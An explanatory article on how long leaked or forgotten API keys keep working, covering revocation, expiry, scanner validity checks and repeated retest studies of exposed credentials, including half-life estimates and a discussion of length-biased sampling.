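# How long leaked and forgotten API keys remain valid

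## What an API key is and how it can stop working

An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use the service. API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service that other programs communicate with. Programs use keys to charge cards, fetch weather forecasts or query language models, for example. When a request comes in, the provider (the company that issued the key) looks up the key in its records. If it finds a valid entry, it carries out the request and, for a paid service, bills the account linked to the key.

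An API key has leaked when people its owner did not mean to give it to can read it. This often happens because programmers paste keys into code and then publish the code. A forgotten key is one that nobody keeps track of any more, whether or not it has leaked. Both kinds can keep working for years, because in many cases nobody set an end date or switched the key off. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves and hold keys to do so. If an agent keeps running after its operator (the person or organisation that set it up) has stopped watching it, it can still do whatever its working keys allow.

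### Why possession is enough

Anthropic's *Authentication*, a page in the Claude developer manual, describes an API key as a static secret that the program sends with every request. Static means that the string stays the same, even after five years. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, calls such strings bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving anything further. The provider therefore cannot tell the owner from a thief by the key alone. Sending the key with each request also makes it more likely to end up in a log file, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys*.

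An API key is a kind of credential, which is anything that grants access when someone presents it. Engineers often call credentials "secrets". In SE Radio's 2026 podcast interview *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel, who works for the scanning company GitGuardian, complains that an API key uses a single string to establish both who is calling and what the caller may do.

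An API key differs from a password mainly in who presents it. A person logs in with a password, so the service can also ask for a second proof, such as a code from a phone. A program usually runs with nobody there to supply a code, so its key normally has to suffice. For example, GitHub, the code-sharing site, also runs the npm registry, from which JavaScript programmers download packages. Some npm tokens could skip the second factor, and an attacker with a leaked one could take over the account and create new tokens, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). The new tokens would have kept working even after the leaked one was revoked. GitHub now requires the second factor for such actions.

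A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. At Google Cloud, its key file holds a private cryptographic key, which the program never sends. The program uses the key to sign a short statement, then trades the statement for an access token that lasts one hour by default. Less can leak in transit, but anyone who copies the file can also sign statements and get a new token every hour, and the file never expires unless someone has set a limit.

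The access token in that exchange is what the service sees. Google Cloud compares tokens to hotel keys: the guest shows documents at the desk and gets a key that opens one room and the guest lift. Google does not count tokens as credentials, but the wider usage is more helpful here because a thief can also gain access with a stolen token. An access token that expires within minutes or hours is called a short-lived token. It may come with a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token without logging in again. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token. A thief who takes only that access token can use it for an hour at most, but one who also takes the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens for as long as the provider accepts it. Some providers let programs do without a lasting key through workload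 identity federation, in which the program proves its identity with a signed statement from the platform it runs on and gets a short-lived token in return.

### Exposed, live, in use, misused

Reports about leaked keys often don't distinguish between four facts: whether outsiders can read the key, whether the provider still accepts it, whether the owner still uses it, and whether anyone else has abused it.

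Exposure is the easiest to count. McDaniel told SE Radio that GitGuardian found 28.65 million credentials that programmers had added to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The count does not show how many of them were live. A live key is one that the issuing service still accepts when someone tests it.

A working API key may be used in a company's payment system or left over from an abandoned project. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* lists forgotten but still active credentials in old repositories (project folders stored with their history) as a common route to exposure. Both keys are equally useful to a thief, but revoking the first stops the company's payments, while revoking the second breaks nothing. An owner who has lost track of a key may not know whether it is still in use.

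An attacker can finish misusing a leaked key before anyone checks whether it still works. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which an attacker used one leaked Amazon key to start 140 rented servers, which cost $6,000 overnight. If the owner had revoked the key the next morning, every later test would have found it invalid. For this reason, GitHub advises owners to make sure that nobody has already used an exposed credential to gain access, even if it is now inactive. A key can also stay public and valid for years without any attacker taking it.

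### How a scanner tests a key

Secret scanning is the automatic search of code and other text for credentials. Leon writes in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that the best scanners in 2019 checked only whether a string looked like a key, based on its pattern and apparent randomness, and produced many false alarms. TruffleHog, a scanner made by Leon's company, Truffle Security, also tests whether the key works. GitHub does the same. According to its *Remediation made simple* (2023), its validity checks for its own tokens can sometimes also establish whether a token was ever active, which rules out strings that were never keys.

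To test whether a key still works, a scanner identifies the provider from the key's pattern, sends that provider a request with the key attached, and reads the reply. According to GitHub's *Validity checks*, GitHub typically uses a GET request, which reads data without changing it, and sends it to the least intrusive address available and to one that returns no personal information. GitHub then marks the key as active, inactive or unknown. According to Truffle Security's *Verification caching*, TruffleHog stores earlier results because too many tests, even read-only ones, can lock the owner's account.

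Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a server should answer an expired, revoked or malformed token with the error code 401, so a plain 401 does not reveal which of these happened. Code 403 with the label "insufficient scope" means that the token is live but does not cover this request. Servers also refuse requests for billing reasons. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 402 for a billing problem, and OpenAI returns 429 when an account has used up its prepaid credit.

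Tests can also produce false negatives. OpenAI also returns a 401 when a request comes from an internet address outside the owner's permitted list, so a scanner that treats every 401 as a dead key will misclassify some keys that still work from the owner's office. This error is minor, since a thief at an outside address would also be refused. Still, a test only shows whether the provider accepted the key from one place at one moment. Even a correct "inactive" result may not be permanent, because Anthropic lets owners disable a key and later enable it again.

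### Why deleting the key from the file does not help

Deleting an API key from published code does not disable it. The provider checks keys against its own records, not the published code, so the key stays valid until someone changes those records.

Deleting a key from the current code does not hide it, because Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, keeps every earlier version, and anyone can retrieve the one containing the key. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that copies also survive in other people's clones and forks (their own copies of the project) and in GitHub's cached pages. The guide advises owners to revoke or replace the key first, and adds that this may be all they need to do. Rewriting the history afterwards is laborious and can reveal what the owner wanted to hide, because people with an older copy can compare the two versions.

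Basak and colleagues collected 54 web articles and forum posts with advice on handling secrets. Only six advised revoking an exposed secret and then cleaning the history, while 28 recommended buying or installing a system to store secrets. Practitioners seem to write much more about keeping keys out of code than about what to do once a key is there.

### Six events that can end a key

A key stops working at the earliest of these events:

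1. expiry, the end of the key at a date fixed when someone created it;
2. revocation by the owner, a decision to make the key stop working;
3. revocation by the provider;
4. an idleness rule, under which the provider shuts off keys that have gone unused for a set time;
5. retirement of the key type, when the provider stops accepting a whole class of keys;
6. closure of the account behind the key, or loss of payment.

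An API key stops working when the first of the six events happens. If none of them ever happens, the key stays valid indefinitely. A leak is not one of these events, so it affects when the key stops working only if it prompts the owner or the provider to act.

GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* covers the first four ways a key can stop working, for a single provider. Tokens can have an expiry date, and their owners can revoke them. GitHub revokes a valid GitHub token when someone pushes it to a public repository. It also revokes any token reported through a special address, which people can use without identifying themselves. When an app creates more than ten tokens for the same user and the same permissions, GitHub revokes the oldest. A personal token also stops working if it goes unused for a year.

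Owners often revoke a key as part of rotation, which means replacing an old key with a new one. Anthropic recommends creating the new key, deploying it, confirming that requests succeed, and only then deleting the old key. An owner who stops before the last step has two live keys and may remember only one. A service may also keep accepting a key for a while after it is deleted. The revocation delay is the time between deleting a key and the last request the service accepts with it.

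When a provider retires a type of key, it disables used and unused keys alike. On 9 December 2025, npm permanently revoked all remaining "classic" tokens, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), and people who log in now get a session token that lasts two hours. A provider can also retire a type of key for only one service. Researchers at Truffle Security found that Google keys that site owners had put in public web pages, for services such as maps, could silently gain access to Google's Gemini models. Google then set September 2026 as the date by which Gemini would reject standard keys entirely, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*.

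The sixth event, a change to the account behind the key, has the least consistent effects. When a customer closes an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, access to its services ends, but the closure can take several hours to reach every region, and the customer can reopen the account within 90 days. The account may also belong to a single person. At Anthropic, a personal key stops working when its owner loses access to the organisation, but a workspace key, which is an older type, keeps working even if its creator leaves. Loss of payment has a weaker effect, blocking requests but leaving the key in place. At OpenAI, access returns once someone adds credit, so a key that fails for lack of payment may work again later.

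### Three keys

Suppose a developer creates three keys on 1 January 2025 and accidentally publishes them all on 1 March. The developer notices the first that afternoon and revokes it. The second has a 90-day expiry. The third has no expiry and belongs to a project the company has dropped, but the company still pays the provider for other work. The provider does not disable idle keys and still accepts keys of that type.

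| Key | Earliest event | Live on 2 March 2025? | Live on 2 April 2025? | Live in March 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Owner revokes it, 1 March 2025 | No | No | No |
| Second | Expiry, 1 April 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Third | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thief can use the second key for 31 days. If it had leaked on the day it was created, the thief would have had the full 90, so an expiry date limits the damage even if nobody notices the leak. A scanner that tests all three keys on 2 April gets the same 401 response for the first two, which doesn't show that the owner revoked the first and the second expired. The third key is exposed and still works, though its owner doesn't use it, and the test can't show whether anyone has misused it.

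A rule that revokes keys after a year without use would probably disable the third key. But GitHub describes its rule as depending on whether a token has been used, without specifying by whom. Under a rule like that, a thief who sends a request every few months would presumably keep the key valid.

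## Leaked keys tested again months and years later

Finding out how long leaked keys last requires testing the same keys again months or years later, since a single test shows only whether a key works that day. Two companies that sell secret scanners and one group of university researchers have published such repeat tests.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a median exposure of 784 days for credentials that still worked at the time of a one-off scan. This figure doesn't show how long leaked keys usually remain valid, because it excludes those that stopped working before the scan.

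### The first month

The first few days are the best documented. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2024* (2024) reports on 644,947 credentials that the company found in public GitHub code during 2023 and that worked when first tested. GitGuardian emailed the programmer who had published each one, then tested the credential up to 13 times over about five days. Within an hour of the email, 2.6% had stopped working, and after five days 91.6% still worked.

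The 91.6% figure excludes Google Cloud keys, Google API keys and MongoDB database logins, which made up 50% of the observations. GitGuardian left them out so that they would not dominate the result. Elsewhere the company reports that 33,242 credentials were revoked within five days. If that count covers all 644,947, about 5% had stopped working by then, compared with 8.4% when the three types are excluded and about 2% among those three types alone.

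Survival rates varied widely by type of key. After five days, 95.5% of keys for Algolia, a search service, still worked, compared with 66.6% of AWS keys, 58.5% of OpenAI keys and 24% of keys for the game company Riot Games. The low Riot Games figure may reflect unusually careful gamers, as GitGuardian jokingly suggests, or keys designed to expire quickly. Testing a key doesn't show whether it was revoked or expired.

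Leon followed keys for longer in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*. Leon's company collected 10,000 live credentials that programmers published on GitHub between 28 September and 17 October 2023, and tested each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked. The study stopped there, so the "never" in its title is a guess. Leon says that owners who revoked a key most likely did so in the first three days. If that means more than half of the revocations, at least 13% of the keys had been revoked by day three, a faster start than in GitGuardian's data. Many owners removed a key from GitHub without revoking it, and more than half of the keys that disappeared from GitHub still worked.

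### Keys from 2022, tested in 2025 and 2026

The longest follow-up is also GitGuardian's, which retested valid credentials from 2022. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reported that 70% were still active. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) dates that test to January 2025, gives the figure as "nearly 70%", and adds that just over 64% of the same credentials worked in a second test in January 2026.

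GitGuardian also published a chart that covers credentials from later years:

| Year of the leak | Time since the leak in January 2026 | Still live | No longer live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% | 36% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% | 34% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% | 30% |
| 2025 | up to 1 year | 77% | 23% |

The chart labels the last group "rotated", although some of those keys may simply have expired, and none of them need have a replacement.

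The newest keys in the table have the highest live share, but this doesn't show that owners are getting slower, because those keys have had the least time to stop working. Comparing keys of the same age is fairer. Two to three years after the leak, nearly 70% of the 2022 keys worked (the January 2025 test), compared with 66% of the 2023 keys (the January 2026 test). That is a slight improvement, although GitGuardian wrote in a blog post about the 2025 report that the problem was getting worse, with more secrets staying valid for longer. The difference is small and could come from a change in the mix of key types rather than anything owners did.

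### How fast the remaining keys stop working

Between January 2025 and January 2026, the share of the 2022 keys that still worked fell by about six percentage points, from 70% to 64%. This means that 8.6% of the keys still live in January 2025 had stopped working a year later (1 − 64/70 = 0.086).

Suppose the same fraction stopped every year. The number of live keys would then halve after *t* years, where 0.914 to the power *t* equals one half:

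t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.914 ≈ 7.7 years

This is the half-life of the remaining keys. At that pace, 32% of the credentials GitGuardian found working in 2022 would still work in autumn 2033.

The 7.7 is a rough estimate, because GitGuardian rounds its percentages and a small change in either one has a large effect on the result. "Nearly 70%", printed elsewhere as 70%, probably means between 69.5% and 70%. "Over 64%", printed elsewhere as 64%, probably means between 64% and 64.5%. The table shows the highest and lowest results these ranges allow, both for this calculation and for the tempting shortcut of treating the 2023 and 2022 keys as one group that GitGuardian tested a year apart.

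| Figures used | Live keys that stop in a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 keys, from 70.0% to 64.0% | 8.6% | 7.7 years |
| 2022 keys, from 69.5% to 64.5% | 7.2% | 9.3 years |
| 2023 keys against 2022 keys, from 66.5% to 64.0% | 3.8% | 18 years |
| 2023 keys against 2022 keys, from 65.5% to 64.5% | 1.5% | 45 years |

GitGuardian's wording fits a half-life of 7.7 to a little over nine years. The shortcut of comparing keys from different years gives anything from 18 to 45 years. It is unreliable because each year's keys are a different set, and the two-point gap between them is so small that rounding can greatly change the result.

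Sampling error matters much less here than rounding. The 2025 report covers more than 115,000 credentials that were initially valid, but gives no count for each year. Even if only a tenth of them dated from 2022, a random sample of that size would put the share still valid within about one percentage point of the true value. However, the sample may not have been random. GitGuardian found 644,947 working credentials in 2023 alone, so the 115,000 are evidently a selection, and the company does not explain how it chose them.

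The 2022 keys must have stopped working faster at first than they did in 2025. Extending the 2025 loss rate of 8.6% a year back from January 2025 to mid-2022 gives a live share of 88% at the time of the leak. The true share was 100%, because GitGuardian included only credentials that worked, so roughly 12% of the keys must have been lost early, on top of the slow loss. The credentials from 2025 also suggest a fast early loss. They had been public for about six months on average when GitGuardian tested them, and 23% had already stopped working. At that pace, only 16% of the 2022 keys would have been live three and a half years later, in January 2026, but 64% were.

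Owners and providers, then, tend to revoke a leaked key early or not for years. GitGuardian's figures fit two explanations. Each owner may start out attentive and then lose interest, or some owners may revoke keys promptly while others hardly ever do. If a quarter of owners revoked a leaked key within days and the rest hardly ever did, the overall revocation rate would drop sharply after the first week even though nobody's habits had changed, because the prompt owners would have no live keys left. Under either explanation, a leaked key that has worked for three years will probably work for a fourth.

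A half-life also assumes no sudden changes. In December 2025, npm revoked all its remaining classic tokens at once, including any that might otherwise have lasted for decades. A similar decision by Google or MongoDB could invalidate the projection for 2033.

### AWS keys in August 2026

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* contains the most detailed retest, though it covers only AWS. Between August 2022 and August 2026, the company's scanners found 64,024 different AWS keys in public places, each of them live when first found. Truffle had both parts of the key, the identifier and the secret, for 10,616 of them. When it tested those again on 10 August 2026, 9,308 (88%) still worked.

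Truffle then used each live key to query AWS about the account it belonged to. Most keys lacked permission for most of these queries, so every further figure is based on a smaller group of keys.

AWS returned a creation date for 2,903 keys. Their median age was 1,831 days, just over five years, and the oldest was 17.4 years old. Only 25 were less than a month old. These ages are counted from the day the owner created the key, not the day it leaked. Half of the keys were created before August 2021, a year before the earliest of Truffle's finds. A five-year-old key could have stayed private for four years before it leaked. The median also covers only keys that still worked, so it doesn't measure how long a typical leaked key lasts.

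Of the same 2,903 keys, 398 (13.7%) belonged to a user who also had a newer key. This is consistent with a half-finished rotation, although some owners may have created the second key for another purpose. Truffle concludes that owners never rotated, superseded or cleaned up the other 86%, but some of those keys may have been superseded. If an owner moved the program to a different user or to short-lived tokens, the old key would still be the original user's only key, just as if the owner had done nothing.

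AWS had noticed some of these leaks itself. At least 929 (12%) of the 7,590 live keys that belonged to ordinary users, rather than the account's all-powerful root login, carried a restriction that AWS attaches to keys it knows to be exposed. The true share is probably higher, because Truffle could read the list of restrictions for only 1,157 of the users. But it is probably well below 80% (929 of 1,157), because users under this restriction were more likely than others to be able to read the list. A restricted key can do less than before, but it still counts as live in the retest because AWS still recognises it. AWS told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, that it notifies affected customers and applies such restrictions without disrupting their systems.

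Truffle could read the previous month's spending for 1,059 accounts, and the median was $0.03. Truffle thinks the typical leaked key gives access to an abandoned experiment, which costs the owner nothing and so gives them no reason to check it. But fifty accounts had spent more than $1,000 in July 2026, nine of them more than $10,000, and the 1,059 accounts together had spent $420,631. Truffle also traced 768 live keys that each gave full control of a company account.

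This is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's blog post, which describes the long-lived credentials in its data as real keys to production systems, not test credentials. As evidence, the post cites the mix of key types among those still valid. Cloud credentials rose from just under 10% in 2023 to almost 16% in 2024, while database credentials fell from over 13% to under 7%. But a cloud key can belong to a bank or to a student's weekend project, and its type doesn't show which. Truffle's spending figures are better evidence on this point, at least for AWS. Still, an account that costs three cents a month can hold customer records, and the figures don't cover databases outside AWS.

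### Why 88% and 64% are not comparable

Comparing the two headline figures suggests that owners neglect AWS keys more than other credentials, but the five-day data suggest the opposite. GitGuardian found that a third of leaked AWS keys had stopped working within five days in 2023, far more than for most types. Yet Truffle found that only 12% had stopped working after as much as four years.

The two companies' results probably conflict mostly because of when each company first saw the keys. GitGuardian scans new code as programmers publish it and tests any credential it finds almost at once. Truffle searched old project histories, software packages and datasets as well as new code. Its largest source was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and most of the datasets containing keys were repackaged copies of older public code. By the time a scanner reaches such a copy,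 owners who act quickly have already revoked their keys.

The share of leaked keys reported as still valid can depend heavily on when scanning begins. Suppose 100 AWS keys leak and 33 stop working within five days. A company that first scans a year later finds the other 67 live. When it retests them, 59 still work, so it correctly reports that 88% of the keys it had found live are still live. A company that had tracked all 100 from the first day would report 59%.

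Whether a leaked key is revoked also depends on where it leaked, even among keys of the same type. In autumn 2025, Truffle Security scanned all of GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, for *Leaked and Still Live*. It found more than 22,000 live credentials of 289 types and told their owners and providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Truffle also found that AWS keys on GitHub were roughly four times as likely to be revoked as those on the other two sites. It attributes the difference to GitHub's arrangement for reporting leaked keys to the companies that issued them.

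Researchers who warn owners about leaked keys also change how long those keys stay valid. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the code of about ten million websites for keys and emailed the sites that exposed them. Of the keys they found, 1,175 worked on the day of the first emails, 865 two weeks later, and 660 (56%) after 172 days. The keys again stopped working fastest at the beginning, with 26% gone in the first two weeks and 24% of the remainder over the next five months. Even that slower rate implies a half-life of about 13 months, far shorter than the seven to nine years for GitGuardian's old keys. The emails to owners probably explain part of the gap, although GitGuardian had also emailed programmers years earlier.

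In this study too, revocation varied widely between services. Of the AWS keys, 55% were revoked, compared with only one Telegram key and one key for the link shortener Bitly. The counts are incomplete because Alibaba, Razorpay and Twilio seem to have blocked the researchers' IP address during some of the tests.

| Tested by | Keys | Time between tests | Still live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | New on GitHub in 2023, three commonest types left out | 5 days | 91.6% |
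| Demir and colleagues | On websites, owners warned | 14 days | 74% |
| Leon | New on GitHub, autumn 2023 | 31 days | 74% |
| Demir and colleagues | On websites, owners warned | 172 days | 56% |
| Truffle Security | On GitLab and Bitbucket, owners warned | 6 months | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian | Found valid in 2025 | up to 1 year | 77% |
| GitGuardian | Found valid in 2022 | 3 to 4 years | just over 64% |
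| Truffle Security | AWS only, many sources | up to 4 years | 88% |

These rows shouldn't be joined into one curve because they cover different groups of keys. The combined curve would show the share of live keys dropping to 74% after a month, then to 56%, and then rising to 88%, which could happen in a single group only if owners reactivated many revoked keys. Within each group that researchers tested repeatedly, the share falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards. That pattern is more reliable than any of the individual percentages.

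### Credentials that no scanner can test

All of these studies start with credentials that worked on a first test, so they leave out the kinds a scanner cannot test. A password in a line of code, or a token a company made for its own internal system, usually does not show which service accepts it, so the scanner has nowhere to send it. GitGuardian classed 58% of the credentials it found in public code in 2024 as generic, meaning it could not tie them to a particular service. Among its business customers, 46% of the leaked credentials it rates as critical have no validity test. Demir and colleagues recognised 557 types of credential on the web but tested credentials for only 14 services.

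Untestable credentials could last longer or shorter than the rest. An internal password has no outside provider to spot the leak and revoke it, so it might last longer, but it becomes useless once the company shuts down the server it opens.

The result looks very different for private keys, one kind of generic credential that has left a public record. A private key is the secret half of a key pair that, among other uses, lets a website prove its identity. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them, about 45,000, to the public record of website certificates. Half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid, about an eighth of the number of keys that had a valid one when they leaked. The comparison is rough, because one key can have several certificates and the keys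 leaked at different times. Website certificates expire, so most of the others probably lapsed without anyone noticing the leak.

### Commercial interests and unpublished data

GitGuardian and Truffle Security both sell software that finds leaked credentials, so both benefit when the problem looks large. The 2026 GitGuardian report ends with links to a free trial and a demonstration. Truffle published its AWS retest together with a new product for investigating AWS keys, and discloses this near the top of the retest.

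The bias shows mainly in the wording. Leon's title says "never" about a period of 31 days. GitGuardian's web page for the 2025 report says that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 are still valid, but omits that this counts only secrets that were valid when found. The difference can be large. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials in settings files for MCP, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and only 8.8% of them worked at the time. If 64% of the working ones lasted for four years, they would make up less than 6% of everything found.

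There is less reason to doubt the measurements themselves. A company trying to alarm readers probably wouldn't have published a median bill of three cents. Demir and colleagues, who don't sell a scanner, also found more than half of their keys still live after almost six months, even though they had tried to warn the owners. Their figure only partly supports the companies' numbers, because it is well below Truffle's for the same length of time and they used Truffle's free software to find and test the keys.

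AWS, Google or OpenAI could work out from their own records how long exposed keys keep working and which of the six events stopped each one. None of the retests had access to these far better data. AWS described its procedures in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine but gave no numbers.

The scanning companies could also resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing data they already have. GitGuardian's blog post gives the shares of cloud and database credentials among those still valid, but the reports on its retests do not give a survival rate for each type of key. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell whether the 64% reflects slow owners in general or a few types of key that hardly anyone revokes. Truffle has not published when it first found the 10,616 AWS keys. The 12% loss implies a half-life of about five years if the average gap before the retest was one year, and nearly sixteen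 if it was three.

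## Scans of public code and websites for old keys that still work

Researchers can search a large body of public material once, test every credential in it, and work out how long each working one has been there. This is quicker than retesting the same keys over several years, as GitGuardian did with its 2022 keys, and it can cover far more keys. Such scans have found working keys from 2009. But they find long-lived keys much more easily than short-lived ones, so the ages they report are easy to misread.

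By 2019, leaks affected more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, and programmers were adding thousands of new secrets every day. These figures don't measure how old the keys that still work are.

### Half a million live keys in a copy of GitHub

Truffle Security published the largest scan in September 2026. It covers The Stack v3, a dataset for training language models that contains 224 million repositories and 58 billion files of public GitHub code, collected up to 7 August 2025. On 27 and 28 July 2026, the company tried each candidate credential on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 worked.

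The Stack v3 contains only the current version of each project's main branch. It therefore misses keys that programmers deleted before the code was copied, even if those keys still work and anyone can find them in older versions. Leon found that more than half of the keys that disappeared from GitHub still worked, so GitHub's full history probably contains many more live keys than The Stack v3 does.

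Without the history, Truffle could not look up when a programmer first added a key, so it used the date the file last changed. Many keys appeared in more than one place (there were 1.1 million places in all), and for those it used the earliest date. Truffle notes that this tends to make keys look younger than they are, because programmers edit files after putting keys in them.

A file's date can also overstate how long a key has been public. The file may sit in a private project for years and keep its original date when the owner makes the project public. Imported code can cause a similar problem. Marshall, in *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets*, traced the oldest live key on GitLab to a change dated 16 December 2009, almost two years before GitLab existed. Someone must have imported the code later, and the date doesn't show whether outsiders could read it before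 then.

Truffle gives a median age of 784 days for the live keys. A tenth were older than 6.3 years, and the oldest dated from 2009. The company says it counted each key's age up to the day of the test, 27 July 2026, but this is inconsistent with its other figures. A median of 784 days on that date would mean that half of the keys leaked after 3 June 2024, yet Truffle dates only 36.8% of them to 29 February 2024 or later.

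Counting back 784 days from 7 August 2025, when the copy ends, puts the midpoint in June 2023, which does fit Truffle's other figures. The 784 days therefore seem to leave out the 354 days between the end of the copy and the test. Adding them gives a median age of 1,138 days, just over three years, and a tenth of the keys would have been older than 7.3 years.

Truffle also grouped the keys by the protection GitHub offered when the file last changed. GitHub made its alerts about leaked keys free for all public code in February 2023. A year later it turned on push protection by default, which blocks any upload containing a recognisable key unless the programmer overrides the block.

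| File last changed | GitHub's protection at the time | Live keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February 2023 | No free alerts for all public code | 245,959 | 45.2% |
| 28 February 2023 to 28 February 2024 | Free alerts; blocking optional from May 2023 | 97,897 | 18.0% |
| 29 February 2024 to 7 August 2025 | Blocking on by default | 199,843 | 36.8% |

The last period accounts for about 11,600 live keys a month, up from 8,200 in the period before. GitHub was growing and the newer keys had had less time to stop working, so the increase doesn't mean that blocking failed. Truffle estimates that blocking roughly halves the rate at which the keys it covers reach public code. But 51.8% of the live credentials were of kinds that GitHub doesn't block by default.

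GitHub blocks the most common type, Google Cloud service account keys (69,041), but not the next two, MongoDB database logins (51,067) and Google API keys (33,343). The same three types made up half of the observations in GitGuardian's five-day test, so they are common in old code at least partly because programmers leak so many of them.

GitHub takes no action on Google API keys because a key for showing a map, which belongs in a public web page, begins with the same characters as a key for the Gemini models, which can run up a bill. A scanner that matches keys by pattern can't tell the two apart either. Owners presumably published some of the 33,343 keys on purpose, so those keys are exposed but not leaked.

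### Are programmers leaking more keys?

Truffle divided the number of live keys from each year by the number of files last changed in that year, to account for GitHub's growth. It found 3.72 live keys per million files for 2014, 9.54 for 2022, 11.09 for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025, and concluded that leaks are denser than ever.

These are counts of live keys, though, not of leaks, and the keys from 2014 had had about eleven more years to stop working. Suppose programmers leaked equally many keys per million files in 2014 and 2025. The yearly loss that would produce the whole difference is then:

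1 − (3.72 / 11.62)^(1/11) ≈ 9.8%

That is close to the 8.6% a year at which GitGuardian's 2022 keys stopped working between its two tests. So the rise since 2014 could come almost entirely from old keys no longer working, with no increase in leaks per file. But the density figures also fit a real increase in leaks combined with a slower loss of old keys.

### Why a scan finds mostly long-lived keys

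Suppose that 100 keys leak every year, spread evenly over the days. Owners revoke half of them within a day, and the other half last ten years. A scan on any day finds the 50 long-lived keys from each of the past ten years, 500 in all. It can find a short-lived key only if that key leaked within the past day. There are on average at most 50/365, or 0.14, such keys, so at most about one scan in seven would find one.

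The keys in this scan that still work have a median age of five years. A typical leaked key lasts far less time, since half of all leaked keys stop working within a day.

The same reasoning works for any steady mix of keys:

live keys at any moment = keys leaked per year × average life in years

A key that lasts ten years is therefore 3,650 times as likely to turn up in a scan as one that lasts a day. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. A list of live keys and their ages isn't enough to correct for it, because very different situations produce nearly the same list. Here is the example again, next to one in which ten times as many keys leak and owners are much more careful:

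| | 100 leaks a year | 1,000 leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked within a day | 50% | 95% |
| Long-lived keys in the scan | 500 | 500 |
| Short-lived keys in the scan | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| Median age of the live keys | 5 years | 5 years |

The Truffle Security scan would miss all short-lived keys, since a key had to last at least the 354 days between the end of the copy and the test to be counted. The title of Truffle's post says that nobody revoked the credentials, but that is true of any list of live keys, because revoked keys are excluded.

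A second error goes in the opposite direction, because the scan records a key's age on the day of the scan rather than its full lifetime. In the example, the long-lived keys are five years old on average but will last ten years. Such a scan therefore understates how long the keys it finds will last, even though it overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts.

Still, a single test can indicate how long a key has worked. A key's string never changes, so a key that works today and was already in a file in 2016 has very probably worked the whole time, unless its owner switched it off and on again. By the corrected count, about 54,000 of the keys in Truffle's scan still worked more than seven years after the date on their file. By comparison, GitGuardian's longest retest covers no more than about four years.

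### Live keys on websites

Demir and colleagues, whose warnings to website owners led to many keys being revoked, also measured how long the keys had been publicly exposed. In a snapshot of about ten million websites from September 2025, they found 1,748 live keys for 14 services. Most of the exposures (84%) were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those in JavaScript files were in bundles, the combined files that build tools produce when a developer publishes a site. One owner explained that a tool had copied every private setting into the public file, including settings the page never used. A search of source code would miss keys that enter a site this way.

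The researchers estimated how long each key had been exposed by searching for its first 15 characters in older recordings of the same pages, using nine recordings in total from a five-year period. The average exposure was 12 months and the longest was 60. The search went back only 60 months, so the oldest keys may have been exposed for longer. The standard deviation was 14 months, more than the average, which suggests that most keys were fairly recent and a minority of old ones raised the average.

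The length of time keys had been exposed varied between services by more than chance would explain. Keys for Slack and Bitly had been public the longest, and keys for the cloud services AWS and Azure for less time. Responses to the warnings followed a similar pattern, with owners revoking AWS keys far more often than Bitly keys. OpenAI keys had also been exposed for a short time, but this may only be because the service became popular recently.

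Demir and colleagues report a drop of about 10% in the first month of exposure and take this to mean that few owners notice a leak and remove the key promptly. That reading is doubtful because every key in the sample was on a website in September 2025, so the older recordings can show when those keys appeared but not when other keys were removed. The 10% may instead be the share of keys that had appeared within the previous month.

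Keys for some services have such a distinctive format that a scanner can recognise one that no longer works, so the study reports both live and dead keys for these services. For Telegram, 186 of 219 keys still worked, as did 277 of 654 for the payment company Stripe, but only 283 of 1,515 AWS keys and 181 of 1,037 OpenAI keys did. The researchers attribute the dead keys for services such as AWS, OpenAI and Stripe to owners who had already revoked or replaced them. If so, owners had disabled more than four in five of the AWS and OpenAI keys on these websites before anyone sent a warning.

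A list of live keys alone would have hidden this. Many owners take a key off the page, some after revoking it and some without revoking it, and those keys appear in neither count, so the figure isn't a survival rate. The method also fails for less distinctive key formats. The scanner flagged 1.9 million strings as possible GitHub tokens, but only 119 worked, and most of the others were probably tracking numbers and similar identifiers.

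### GitHub App keys

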